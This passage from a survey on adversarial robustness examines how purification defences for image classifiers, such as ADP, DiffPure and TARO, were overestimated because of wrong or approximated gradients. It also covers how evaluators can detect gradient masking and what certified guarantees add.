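ADP comes from Yoon, Hwang and Lee's *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021). Its main component is a score network s, which estimates the direction in which an image becomes more probable, ∇ log p. The defence adds noise to the input and then takes ten steps

uᵢ = uᵢ₋₁ + αᵢ₋₁ s(uᵢ₋₁),

where αᵢ₋₁ is the step size. It does this ten times with fresh noise and averages the classifier's probabilities.

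The defence's developers attacked it with BPDA, including variants that mixed the classifier's gradient with the output of the score network. Croce and colleagues noticed that BPDA was unnecessary, because every operation in the defence is a differentiable pass through a network. They ran ten steps of APGD with the true gradient, averaged over 200 noise draws per step, and accuracy fell from the reported 69.7% to 33.7%. Lee and Kim independently measured 33.5%.

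Here the main cause of the drop was a wrong gradient, but unlike SOAP, the defence kept a substantial part of its accuracy. The static model scores 0% under attack, so the purification added about 34 points against the strongest attacks tried so far. Adversarial training gives about twice as much, with no extra time per image.

Croce and colleagues suggest that slow inference could become an advantage if it increases the attacker's computation even more than the defender's. ADP gives only weak support for this. The successful attack needed 2,000 gradient computations per image, while the defence purifies an image ten times to classify it. Running PGD for a few hundred steps against an ordinary network gives a similar ratio of attacker to defender computation.

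### When the static model is already robust

SODEF, HD, AID-purifier and reversal by natural supervision all scored below their static models. With 1,000 test images, the sampling error of each accuracy is about 1.6 points, so some of these differences are too small to show harm on their own. HD scored two points below one static model and matched two others. AID-purifier's losses are clearer, at 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 points on CIFAR-100.

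A purifier can reduce robustness because it also changes the image. If the attacker may change each pixel by up to ε and the purifier by up to ε_d, the image that reaches the classifier can differ from the original by up to ε + ε_d. HD sets ε_d to 8/255, the same as the attacker's ε. An attacker who can steer the solver can therefore reach images outside the limit for an attack on the static model.

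AID-purifier did help on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. It raised accuracy from the static model's 10.5% to 29.1%, though a longer attack reduced this to 25.0%. Ordinary adversarial training reaches more than 40% on SVHN. In this study, optimisation added robustness only where the static model had little, and never as much as good training would have.

Some processing after training may still help if it doesn't depend on the input. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, project a trained network's last-layer features onto the directions their analysis identifies as most robust. They compute the projection once, from the training data, and build it into the network's final weights, so inference takes no longer than before and an attacker has no solver to differentiate through. They report consistent gains over the static model under both adaptive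 and transfer attacks.

### Diffusion purification samples instead of minimising

Since 2022, much of the work on purification has used diffusion models. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a version called DiffPure. It first mixes the input with noise,

x_t = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ξ,

where ξ is Gaussian and α is a little below 1. It then removes the noise in many small steps with a diffusion model, adding some fresh noise at each step, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier.

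DiffPure has no inner problem, because it samples an image and does not minimise anything. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, recall an earlier result that with an ideal diffusion model, the probability of an output u is proportional to

p(u) · exp(−α‖u − x‖₂² / (2(1 − α))),

where p is the density of natural images. A purifier that optimises would look for the single u that makes this product largest, which is the same as minimising

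α‖u − x‖₂² / (2(1 − α)) − log p(u).

Both methods therefore balance closeness to the input against resemblance to natural images. When the function that combines the two has two minima, a minimiser chooses the lower one, so its output can jump as the input changes. A sampler returns a point near either minimum at random, with probabilities that shift gradually as the input changes.

Nie and colleagues argue that the added noise washes out the perturbation, and they prove that noisy clean images and noisy attacked images become more alike as the noise increases. Noise also makes images of cats and dogs more alike, so the amount matters. At the usual setting for CIFAR-10, the noise in each pixel is about five times as large as a change of 8/255. However, the attacker coordinates the changes across all 3,072 numbers in the image, while the noise in different pixels is independent. If every number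 changes by the full 8/255, the noisy attacked image still lies about ten standard deviations from the noisy clean one along the direction of the perturbation. The noise alone therefore doesn't hide the attack, and the denoiser has to remove the perturbation.

Another theorem in the paper bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one. The bound contains the full length of the perturbation plus terms that grow with the noise, so it does not prove that purification removes the perturbation either.

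The case for DiffPure therefore rested on experiments. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, with gradients computed by the adjoint method, it kept 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about five points more than the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. Nie and colleagues tested 512 images because the attack was so slow, and they list slow inference as one of DiffPure's two major limitations.

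### What correct gradients changed

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with direct backpropagation. To save memory, they computed the gradient through a process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, then tested the resulting images on the real defence. Under PGD with averaging over the noise, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with direct backpropagation. The attack and budget were the same, so the wrong adjoint gradients account for the difference.

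DiffPure's measured accuracy also depended on the attack. With the better gradients, it was 63.6% under AutoAttack, nearly 17 points higher than under PGD. AutoAttack was built for deterministic classifiers, and using it on DiffPure, which is randomised, accounted for some of DiffPure's apparent advantage over adversarial training.

The clearest evidence against BPDA comes from GDMP, a guided purifier that pulls the image back towards the input at each denoising step to preserve its content. Lee and Kim tried measuring closeness to the input with squared error and with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity.

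| Guidance | Clean images | BPDA | PGD with gradients through the purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Squared error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| SSIM | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

All three have almost the same accuracy under BPDA, but their accuracies under the better attack range from 38% to 7%. The difference between the last two columns comes from a wrong gradient. The decline down the last column reflects a real weakness, because the guidance pulls the image towards the input, which contains the perturbation.

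*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes BPDA's failure here to the identity function being a poor approximation of diffusion purifiers. These purifiers change the structure of even clean images, whereas blurring and JPEG compression leave an image almost unchanged.

This makes some older comparisons hard to interpret. Nie and colleagues used BPDA to compare several generative models on detecting eyeglasses in photographs of faces, at a budget of 16/255. A GAN projection found by optimisation kept 10.8% accuracy, while one found in a single step by an encoder network kept 75.0%. The optimised projection may have done worse because it reproduced more of the perturbation, as longer runs of Defense-GAN's solver did. But optimisation also reconstructs the input more faithfully, which makes BPDA a better attack, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

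BPDA remains in use because it requires little computation. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) purifies sound recordings before a detector decides whether they are genuine. It uses BPDA with averaging because backpropagating through the diffusion process takes too much computation. If audio purifiers behave like image purifiers, the resulting robustness figures could be far too high.

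Other evaluators computed exact gradients. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, store only the image at each step and recompute the rest one segment at a time, which keeps memory use almost constant even for 1,000 steps. Their attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy from 70.6% to 46.9% with one classifier and from 71.3% to 45.3% with a larger one. *ADBM* (2024) also recomputes steps to get the full gradient, and reports 45.8%. These results are close to the 46.8% that Lee and Kim found with a shorter process, which suggests that it was a good substitute for the full one.

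Kang and colleagues credit part of their attack's success to an extra loss term that pushes the intermediate images off course. Kassis and colleagues tested this term with their own gradient code. For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, it made no difference under majority vote, and on ImageNet it weakened the attack by about nine points. Most of the original attack's success therefore probably came from the exact gradient.

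Even code for exact gradients can contain errors. Kassis and colleagues found several in earlier attacks, such as rounding that made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. The most serious error was leaving out the guidance gradients. MimicDiffusion, a purifier, starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack without these gradients has no useful gradient. Its reported accuracy was 92.7%, but when Kassis and colleagues included the guidance gradients, a majority vote over 128 purifications was correct for only 25.8% of images.

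### One purification or many

Early evaluations of diffusion purifiers ran the purifier once on the final attacked image and recorded the answer. Wang, Fu and colleagues (*DiffHammer*, 2024) object that an attacker can submit an image repeatedly, so a single run understates the risk. They count an image as broken if any of several purifications leads to a wrong label.

Kassis and colleagues measured DiffPure in this way and also by majority vote over ten purifications. They used 256 CIFAR-10 images, a budget of 8/255 and up to 100 attack steps.

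| Gradient | One wrong answer in ten counts as failure | Majority vote of ten |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% |
| Exact | 17.2% | 39.5% |

The table lets us separate the causes. Under majority vote, replacing BPDA with exact gradients lowers accuracy by 33 points, which is the effect of the wrong gradient. With exact gradients, counting any single error as a failure, instead of taking the majority, lowers accuracy by another 22 points because more random runs are considered. The vote is correct on 91.0% of clean images, so the remaining loss under majority vote is a real weakness in which, for about half of the images, some perturbation within the budget misleads most purifications.

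The 17.2% figure comes from a harsh test. The attack checks ten purifications after each step and stops at the first error, so it may examine up to 1,000 in total. An image that the defence gets wrong only once in a hundred tries would almost certainly count as broken. This is the right standard for a system that lets an attacker retry freely, but it is too strict for one that limits attempts or takes a vote.

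The number of random draws affects the attack as well as the scoring, and Kassis and colleagues used up to 128 per step in some experiments. Wang and colleagues think it is a mistake to average over all draws, because runs that are hard to fool can obscure the useful gradients from the others, so their attack concentrates on the vulnerable runs. But when Kassis and colleagues tested this attack with exact gradients, it beat the ordinary attack by only three images out of 256 against DiffPure under majority vote, and against GDMP it did worse.

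Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, limited by a measure of perceptual similarity instead of a norm. The attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even with a vote over 128 purifications. This is also a real weakness, but the attack falls outside the ℓ∞ budget, so the result does not contradict the 39.5%.

### How much the purification removes

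If DiffPure worked by removing perturbations, it should work about as well without randomness. Nie and colleagues tested a deterministic version of the denoising process with the same diffusion model. Its accuracy on clean images was 90.8%, slightly better than the original's, but its accuracy under attack was only 39.9%, compared with 70.6% for the original. They suggested that having less randomness made it more vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Given the later results, both versions may instead have been about equally weak, with the adjoint-based attack working better against the deterministic one.

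*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests diffusion purifiers against an attacker who knows the random numbers in advance. It concludes that the purifiers rely on randomness to evade the most effective attack directions and cannot remove perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* maps how purifiers respond to small changes and reaches a milder conclusion, that purification often weakens or redirects a perturbation but rarely restores the original image.

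DiffPure still makes an undefended classifier, which on its own scores 0% under these attacks, much more robust. Lee and Kim also tested DiffPure with adversarially trained classifiers. The table shows accuracy under PGD with gradients through the purifier, at two noise levels.

| Static model | No purification | 100 noise steps | 200 noise steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.3% | 54.0% | 51.5% |
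| A stronger model, trained with generated images | 69.0% | 58.2% | 53.0% |

Purification makes both models less robust, and the better model loses more robustness. Nie and colleagues had found the opposite, but they used adjoint gradients. The result matches the pattern among the nine defences, even though DiffPure uses sampling rather than optimisation.

Lee and Kim purified eight times with gradually increasing noise, which raised the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46.8% to 55.8%, still about ten points below adversarial training with the same type of network. On ImageNet, their purifier had 42.2% accuracy at a budget of 4/255, three points more than the best adversarially trained network in their comparison, but the attack there took only 20 steps instead of 200. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) treats their PGD attack as the standard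 test for such defences.

### Purifiers that maximise a likelihood

Some recent purifiers use a diffusion model but return to optimisation. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, describe the common aim as finding the image that solves

min_u [ D(u, x) + λR(u) ],

where D measures how implausible it is that an attack turned u into x, and R is low for natural images. Score-Opt and LM search for images that the diffusion model considers probable. AAOpt adds a learned model of what perturbations look like, which its developers train on examples of attacks.

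TARO changes how the solver uses the diffusion model. At each step it adds a little noise to one copy of the current image and more noise to another, and denoises both. The lightly noised copy gives a detailed image u_f, which may retain some of the attack. The heavily noised copy gives a smoother image u_c, which may have lost details that the classifier needs. The solver then moves the current image towards the target

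u_c + γ(u_f − u_c).

In the main experiments, γ works best at around 1.5, so the target lies beyond the detailed image. The method has the form of an optimisation, but it uses fresh noise at every step and its target moves, so it never settles on the exact minimiser of a fixed function.

Wesego and Rooshenas attacked these purifiers on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. They approximated the gradient with a single step of the purifier for PGD. They differentiated through the whole purification process for AutoAttack, which took so much computation that they used only 128 images.

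| Purifier | PGD, one-step gradient | AutoAttack, full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score-Opt | 65.0% | 74.2% |
| AAOpt | 85.1% | 85.5% |
| TARO | 88.3% | 71.1% |
| TARO with AAOpt's attack model | 86.9% | 87.5% |

TARO loses 17 points when the attack uses the full gradient, so its higher figure was largely due to a poor approximation. The combined version loses none. If its 87.5% were correct, it would be well above the 75.3% of the most robust model on the RobustBench leaderboard, even though the combined version's underlying static model has no robustness.

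Score-Opt's lead may be partly due to the attack used to measure it. When Lee and Kim compared AutoAttack with PGD on DiffPure, using the same gradients for both, AutoAttack was weaker by 17 points. Score-Opt also did better under AutoAttack with full gradients than under PGD with an approximate gradient, so the full-gradient attack may not be the stronger one. The main comparison does not include PGD with full gradients, which lowered DiffPure's accuracy the most. Sampling error is too small to explain the lead, at about three points for 128 images at this level of accuracy.

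Wesego and Rooshenas checked one possible source of masking. The solver treats its target as fixed while it updates the image, which could block gradients. When they removed this, TARO's accuracy under PGD fell only from 88.3% to 86.5%. They also ran the smooth-perturbation attack that had reduced DiffPure's accuracy to nearly zero. The combined version kept 90.1% accuracy, though they tested only 64 images at a time. These results count in its favour, and most of the nine earlier defences had no comparable results.

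### Certified guarantees

A proof would make the choice of attack irrelevant. The usual route is randomised smoothing, here a majority vote over copies of the input with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the correct label has probability p > ½ under this noise, no perturbation with ℓ₂ norm below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, for example, the guaranteed radius is 0.58. A diffusion model can denoise each copy before classification, which raises p. The proof holds for any denoiser and any classifier, so it doesn't matter whether their gradients are usable.

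Diffusion classifiers use a diffusion model to classify images, without a separate classifier. They add noise to an image, use the model to predict the noise once for each possible class, and choose the class with the smallest average error. Like analysis by synthesis, they compare how well each class explains the image, but they average over noise instead of solving an inner minimisation. Kassis and colleagues count a certified diffusion classifier, published by Huanran Chen and others in 2024, among the methods that get their guarantees from smoothing.

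They left certified methods out of their attacks because the guarantees cover only small ℓ₂ perturbations and need thousands of noisy copies per input. The usual ℓ∞ budget allows a change of 8/255 in every number of a CIFAR-10 image, which has an ℓ₂ norm of 1.74. By the formula, covering that change with σ = 0.25 would require the classifier to be wrong on fewer than two noisy copies in a trillion, and confirming this by sampling would take trillions of runs. With σ = 1, an accuracy of 96% on noisy copies would be enough, but the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel would equal the whole range from black to white.

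## How to tell robustness from a failed attack

Few defences that optimise at test time have a proof of robustness, so the evidence for most of them is that attacks failed. An evaluator has to decide whether the attacks failed because few adversarial examples exist or because the attacks were bad at finding them.

### The five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five behaviours that point to a bad search. Each contradicts something that should hold for any competent attack.

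When a one-step attack beats an iterative one, the iterative attack has probably become stuck at a local optimum, because it can take the same first step and then improve on it. A solver in the defence makes this more likely, because every further step relies on another gradient that may be wrong. Croce and colleagues noticed this pattern in the published results for SOAP, where the one-step fast gradient sign method often reduced accuracy more than the iterative PGD.

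Black-box attacks, which use no gradients from inside the system, should not beat white-box attacks, since a white-box attacker can run them too. A black-box attack that does better is a sign that the white-box attack failed. Athalye and colleagues saw this in the published results for thermometer encoding, where accuracy was 67% against adversarial examples from another network but 80% against the developers' own white-box attack. The comparison is especially useful for a defence with a solver because the black-box attack doesn't need a derivative of the solver.

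With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should succeed on every image, because it can turn the image into a picture of something else. The unrolled attack on Defense-GAN failed this test on most images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of the test that requires no search. If the attacker may change each pixel by 0.5, every image can become the same solid grey. With ten equally common classes, expected accuracy then cannot exceed 10%, whatever the solver does with a grey image.

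If gradient attacks are working, random sampling should not find adversarial examples that they missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more points per image. At Defense-GAN's speed of two-thirds of a second per classification, this would take more than 18 hours per image. Finding nothing is also weak evidence of robustness because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a million random trials have only a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion trials.

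Finally, an attack should succeed more often with a larger budget, because the larger ball contains every image in the smaller one. If it doesn't, the attack may be failing because larger perturbations push the solver into regions where its gradients are worse.

### Masking without the signs

Athalye and colleagues caution that their list of signs may not cover every case of masking. The two-well example shows how a defence with a solver can mask gradients while showing few of these signs. At the clean input, the nearest adversarial example for the exact minimiser is 0.2 away. PGD with the implicit gradient finds none until the budget reaches about 0.45, and a single gradient step needs about 0.55. The iterative attack therefore beats the one-step attack, a larger budget eventually helps, and an unlimited attack succeeds. Over a dataset of such inputs, accuracy would fall smoothly to zero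 as the budget grew, but the whole curve would lie too far to the right.

Random sampling exposes the failure in this example because about 11% of the points within 0.3 of the clean input are adversarial. It would not work in thousands of dimensions. A black-box attack that measures small changes in z would estimate the same implicit gradient and fail as PGD does. An attack that uses only labels could start from a misclassified point and follow the decision boundary to within about 0.2 of the clean input.

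Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, describe a published defence that depends on obfuscated gradients but shows none of the five signs. By then, researchers commonly treated the absence of all five as proof that a defence did not depend on obfuscated gradients. The defence, Parametric Noise Injection, adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights or activations and learns how much to add during adversarial training. They attacked networks for ImageNet photographs with ten steps of PGD and five restarts, then repeated the attack with gradients averaged over several noise draws. The table gives the accuracies for a version of the defence that adds noise to the weights.

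| Network and budget | Without noise, PGD | With noise, PGD | With noise, PGD and averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

(The ResNet-50 networks distinguish 100 classes and used 25 draws per step, while the DeiT-S networks distinguish 1,000 classes and used five.)

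Under ordinary PGD, the noise seems to increase robustness by up to ten points. With averaging, every noisy network is less robust than its counterpart without noise. The noisy networks still keep much of their accuracy because adversarial training made them robust before anyone added noise. At 4/255, the noisy ResNet-50 also labels 82.0% of clean images correctly, compared with 78.1% without noise. The noise may have weakened the attacks used in training as well as those used in testing, so the network became less robust but more accurate on clean images.

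Popovic and colleagues relied on the defence's original paper for the claim that the defence passes the five tests, and did not rerun them. Their own results do confirm that one sign of obfuscation is absent, that of a one-step attack being stronger than an iterative one. At 4/255, the noisy ResNet-50 kept 71.2% accuracy under a one-step attack and 60.6% under PGD. They recommend adding averaged gradients to the list, and acknowledge that even the longer list may miss some cases. Random solver starts are one such case, because the averaged gradient pointed in the wrong direction in the two-well example.

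Researchers still treat the absence of signs of gradient masking as confirmation that there is none. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) concludes from the weakness of a one-step attack that gradient masking is not responsible for its results. The paper also reports an attack that was designed for the defence and combines BPDA with averaging. On one of three datasets, this attack did slightly less damage than ordinary PGD, which suggests that it was not the strongest available.

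### Warning signs with other causes

Each sign shows that an attack is inadequate, but the cause may be the attack's settings. According to Carlini and colleagues, an iterative attack can do worse than a one-step attack because its steps are too large, in which case smaller steps may help. An attack's steps may also be too few or too small to use a larger budget. For example, ten steps of 1/255 from the original image change a pixel by at most 10/255, so raising the budget from 10/255 to 16/255 has no effect.

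The comparison between one-step and iterative attacks also assumes that both run on the system under test. If the evaluator computes perturbations on the static model and transfers them, extra steps may fit them more closely to that model and make them transfer less well. SOAP's reported 51.0% came from such a transfer attack, so the solver may not be the only cause of the odd ranking in its results.

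When a solver uses random restarts, random sampling can turn up apparent adversarial examples that are only solver errors. Suppose a solver mislabels a clean image in 2% of its runs. Among 100,000 random points, an evaluator would expect about 2,000 wrong labels even if no perturbation had any effect. To rule this out, the evaluator has to run the solver repeatedly on each suspected adversarial example and equally often on the clean image.

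Some signs of gradient masking come from real masking in networks that have no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in ordinary networks trained on voting data, and on another network the success of APGD did not rise steadily with the budget. The trained networks were often completely confident in one of two answers. 32-bit arithmetic rounds a probability of 0.99999999 to exactly 1, and the gradient of a loss computed from it is then zero. A modified loss function solved the problem.

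The number of extra images that a black-box attack breaks matters too. AutoAttack runs its black-box component, Square Attack, only on images that its white-box attacks failed to break, so even a sound evaluation may gain a few successes from it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, added a warning to AutoAttack that appears if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. They were prompted by a model whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. Square Attack lowered the accuracy left by the white-box attacks by more than ten points, to 18.5%. Running it from 30 random starts instead of one left 7.4%.

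Masking and robustness can also occur together. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (Bender, Li and colleagues, 2020) interprets high white-box accuracy combined with fair black-box accuracy as a mixture of masking and robustness. ADP fits this description, because better attacks removed only part of its measured robustness.

The amount of gradient masking may change with the perturbation budget. *Keep It Real* (2025) studied purifiers that compress and reconstruct an image with a neural network. One of them, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used gradients computed through the defence, but collapsed under BPDA and black-box attacks. Another, designed to produce realistic images, held up against all of these attacks, and the true gradient usually gave the strongest attack or close to it. But at a budget of 16/255, BPDA sometimes beat the true gradient on this purifier too. The paper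 suggests that perturbations this large push images outside the purifier's training distribution, where its gradients are less useful.

### Tests for a defence with a solver

Croce and colleagues end their study of nine defences with six recommendations:

1. Transfer attacks from the static model, and from other networks if possible.
2. Use black-box attacks to check that the defence is more robust than the static model.
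3. Run a strong white-box attack, such as APGD, on the complete system.
4. Where gradients fail, try several approximations, including gradients at intermediate states of the solver.
5. Average over any randomness, or remove it by fixing the random seed.
6. Design an attack for the particular defence, and check that it does more damage than the general ones.

If a transfer attack brings the full system down to the static model's robust accuracy, the optimisation has added no robustness. If the attack fails, we can conclude much less, because a direct attack may still succeed. On pictures of house numbers, AID-purifier kept 62.0% accuracy against transferred perturbations but only 29.1% against a direct attack. The static model can also mask its own gradients, which weakens the perturbations computed on it. ATLD+ resisted perturbations from its own static model better than those from another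 adversarially trained network, which made Croce and colleagues suspicious. Their stronger attack reduced the static model's accuracy to 7.7%, whereas an earlier attack had left it at 65.4%.

Label-only attacks use neither the solver's gradients nor the system's confidence scores. If they leave the defence and the static model equally accurate, as they did for the anti-adversaries defence, any advantage the defence has under gradient attacks is due to masking. The evaluator first has to check that the attack works on the static model. The developers' own evaluation of anti-adversaries also used label-only attacks, which left 86.0% accuracy both with and without the defence. Accuracy on clean images was 88.0%, and other attacks make the static model misclassify far more images, so the developers' attack had failed on both systems. The main drawback of label-only attacks is computing time,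 since 10,000 queries to a solver as slow as Defense-GAN's take almost two hours per image.

Attacks based on confidence scores are easier to mislead. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defence that systematically distorts the direction an attacker infers from the scores. The paper notes that averaging reduces random error but doesn't remove a consistent bias. The defence did better than two others against attackers who averaged or used another adaptive method. If such a defence leaves the labels unchanged, a label-only attack will still find the adversarial examples.

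To check a gradient, an evaluator can compare it with measured changes in the loss. For a direction d and a small distance h, the two sides of

[L(x + hd) − L(x − hd)] / 2h ≈ d · ∇L(x)

should agree. Each comparison takes two solver runs, which must use the same random starting points. If the sides disagree as h shrinks, the gradient is wrong, perhaps because of a coding error or a poor approximation. Agreement shows only that the gradient is correct, not that it is useful. In the two-well example, the gradient passes this test at the clean input. It predicts that lowering x1 by 0.25 will reduce z by about 0.1, but the exact minimiser falls by 2.1. The evaluator should therefore also compare changes as large as the attack budget. Random directions will rarely reach another well in an image space, so some of the comparisons should move towards images of other classes.

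Fixing the random seed separates the solver's effect on an attack from the effect of its randomness. If the attack still fails, Carlini and colleagues recommend repairing the attack before drawing any conclusion about the defence. If it succeeds only with a fixed seed, either the attack needs more averaging over the randomness or a perturbation that fools one run rarely fools the next. For reversal by natural supervision, fixing the seed reduced accuracy only from 58.4% to 56.4%, so randomness contributed little to the measured robustness. A fixed seed also helps black-box attacks, which often fail on randomised systems.

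Evaluators can compute the attack with a shortened solver and then test it on the full defence. Croce and colleagues did this with HD, whose solver normally takes 20 steps. On one network, perturbations computed with five steps left 61.1% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for perturbations from the static model. The same method can explain why a longer solver seems more robust. If adversarial images found with the short solver still fool the long one, the extra steps only made the gradients worse. Otherwise, the longer solver may remove more of the perturbation, although a new attack on it might still succeed.

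Running the attack with more steps and restarts tests whether it has converged. *MemLoss* (2025) reports that PGD left an adversarially trained network with 52.23% accuracy after 40 steps and 52.10% after 1,000, and interprets this as a lack of gradient obfuscation. This evidence is reasonable for a network without a solver, especially since the paper also uses AutoAttack. But PGD also converges in the two-well example, where it reaches a harmless input.

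The evaluator also needs to attack the exact minimiser and the running solver separately. For a projection onto a generator's range, searching among the generator's own images tests the exact minimiser. For other defences, running the solver much longer with many restarts can approximate the exact minimiser. If only the exact minimiser fails, the apparent protection comes from solver error, and the next attack should account for that error. If only the running solver fails, a better solver might improve the defence. If both withstand strong attacks, this is evidence that the optimisation removes the perturbation.

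Different attacks often break different images, so Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as broken if any attack succeeds on it. Two attacks that each leave 60% accuracy could together leave as little as 20%.

### Checking the attack itself

Testing an attack on a problem where an adversarial example certainly exists helps to tell robustness from a failed attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) does this with a binarisation test. The evaluator keeps the network's feature layers but replaces its final layer with a two-class one. The new layer separates the clean image and points inside the perturbation ball from a few points at the ball's edge, so an adversarial example exists by construction and the attack has to find one. The test also runs a random search for comparison, because finding an example that random search also finds easily is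 only weak evidence that the attack works.

For a purifier, the evaluator could leave the solver in front of the feature layers. An attack that misses the planted examples is too weak to support a claim of robustness. Even if it finds them, it may still miss the original classifier's adversarial examples, because those may lie in wells that are harder to reach.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) automates part of this work. They proposed six indicators that detect problems in the attack's optimisation and a procedure for fixing those problems, and tested the indicators on more than 15 models in three application areas. They also found two kinds of failure that affect many popular attack implementations.

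None of these methods has replaced expert judgement. Carlini and colleagues describe the items on their checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient". Some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy every item, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not satisfy all of them. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the literature on robustness testing, found no single procedure that handles masking in deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems. It also describes work which found that certain training settings caused masking in TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, and so led to overestimates of its robustness.

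The same mistake has appeared in privacy research on model-inversion attacks, which try to reconstruct private training data from a trained model, often by optimisation. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that developers had changed the gradients these attacks depend on but kept testing with fixed attacks and settings. Simple adaptations of the attacks recovered substantially more private information.

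Tramèr and colleagues stress that their successful attacks show the original evaluations were inadequate, but don't show that the ideas behind the defences have no merit. Some versions of those ideas may still improve robustness.

### Why RobustBench excludes these defences

RobustBench accepts only models that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input and contain no optimisation loop. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that a loop makes backpropagation very difficult or extremely computationally intensive, so evaluators usually have to combine hand-written losses for each defence. They acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the ranking, and promise to lift them if a reliable standard test becomes available.

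RobustBench's documentation, which lists models from as recently as 2024, still contains all three restrictions. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue there that defences which violate these restrictions often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They exempt defences with provable guarantees from this criticism. RobustBench welcomes adaptive attacks as additional evidence, but its website says they are impossible to standardise "by definition". If so, defences that can be measured only with an adaptive attack may never qualify for the leaderboard, and their absence from it is not evidence that they are weak.

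SODEF, one of the nine defences, does appear on the leaderboard, presumably because solving a differential equation does not count as an optimisation loop. Its developers reported 71.28% robust accuracy for a version built on a large, adversarially trained network. Croce and colleagues reduced this to 65.02% with a transfer attack and to 64.20% by also counting AutoAttack's successes. The leaderboard lists SODEF at 64.20%, below the 66.56% of its static model.

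### What a certificate adds

A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Even many failed attacks don't prove that an image is safe. That requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the system's answer for that image. The share of test images that the system classifies correctly and that have a certificate is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

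Suppose a defence keeps 60% accuracy under attack and certificates cover 45% of the images. Its true robust accuracy then lies between 45% and 60%. For the 15% of images in between, nobody has found an adversarial example or ruled one out. Better attacks can show that some of these images are vulnerable, but only a proof can show that one is safe. Such a proof holds whether or not the system has usable gradients, and however much computing power an attacker has.

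Certificates often underestimate robustness by a wide margin, so the lack of a certificate is not evidence of vulnerability. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that the underestimate is particularly likely when the network was not trained for certification. Carlini and colleagues add that most certificates cover only the specific images tested and, unlike proofs about cryptographic algorithms, guarantee nothing about a new one.

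A robustness proof for a defence with a solver must cover the program that actually runs, including the solver's errors. In analysis by synthesis, the solver can only overestimate a class's true minimum loss. Overestimating a wrong class's loss does not help an attacker, but overestimating the correct class's loss on an attacked image can make the classifier choose a wrong class. The proof must therefore bound the solver's error at every input within the attack budget, not just at the clean image.

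Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by treating the whole system as a black box, but it requires thousands of solver runs per image. An upper bound on the damage from any attack, such as the one in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, also avoids it if someone proves that the bound is small enough.
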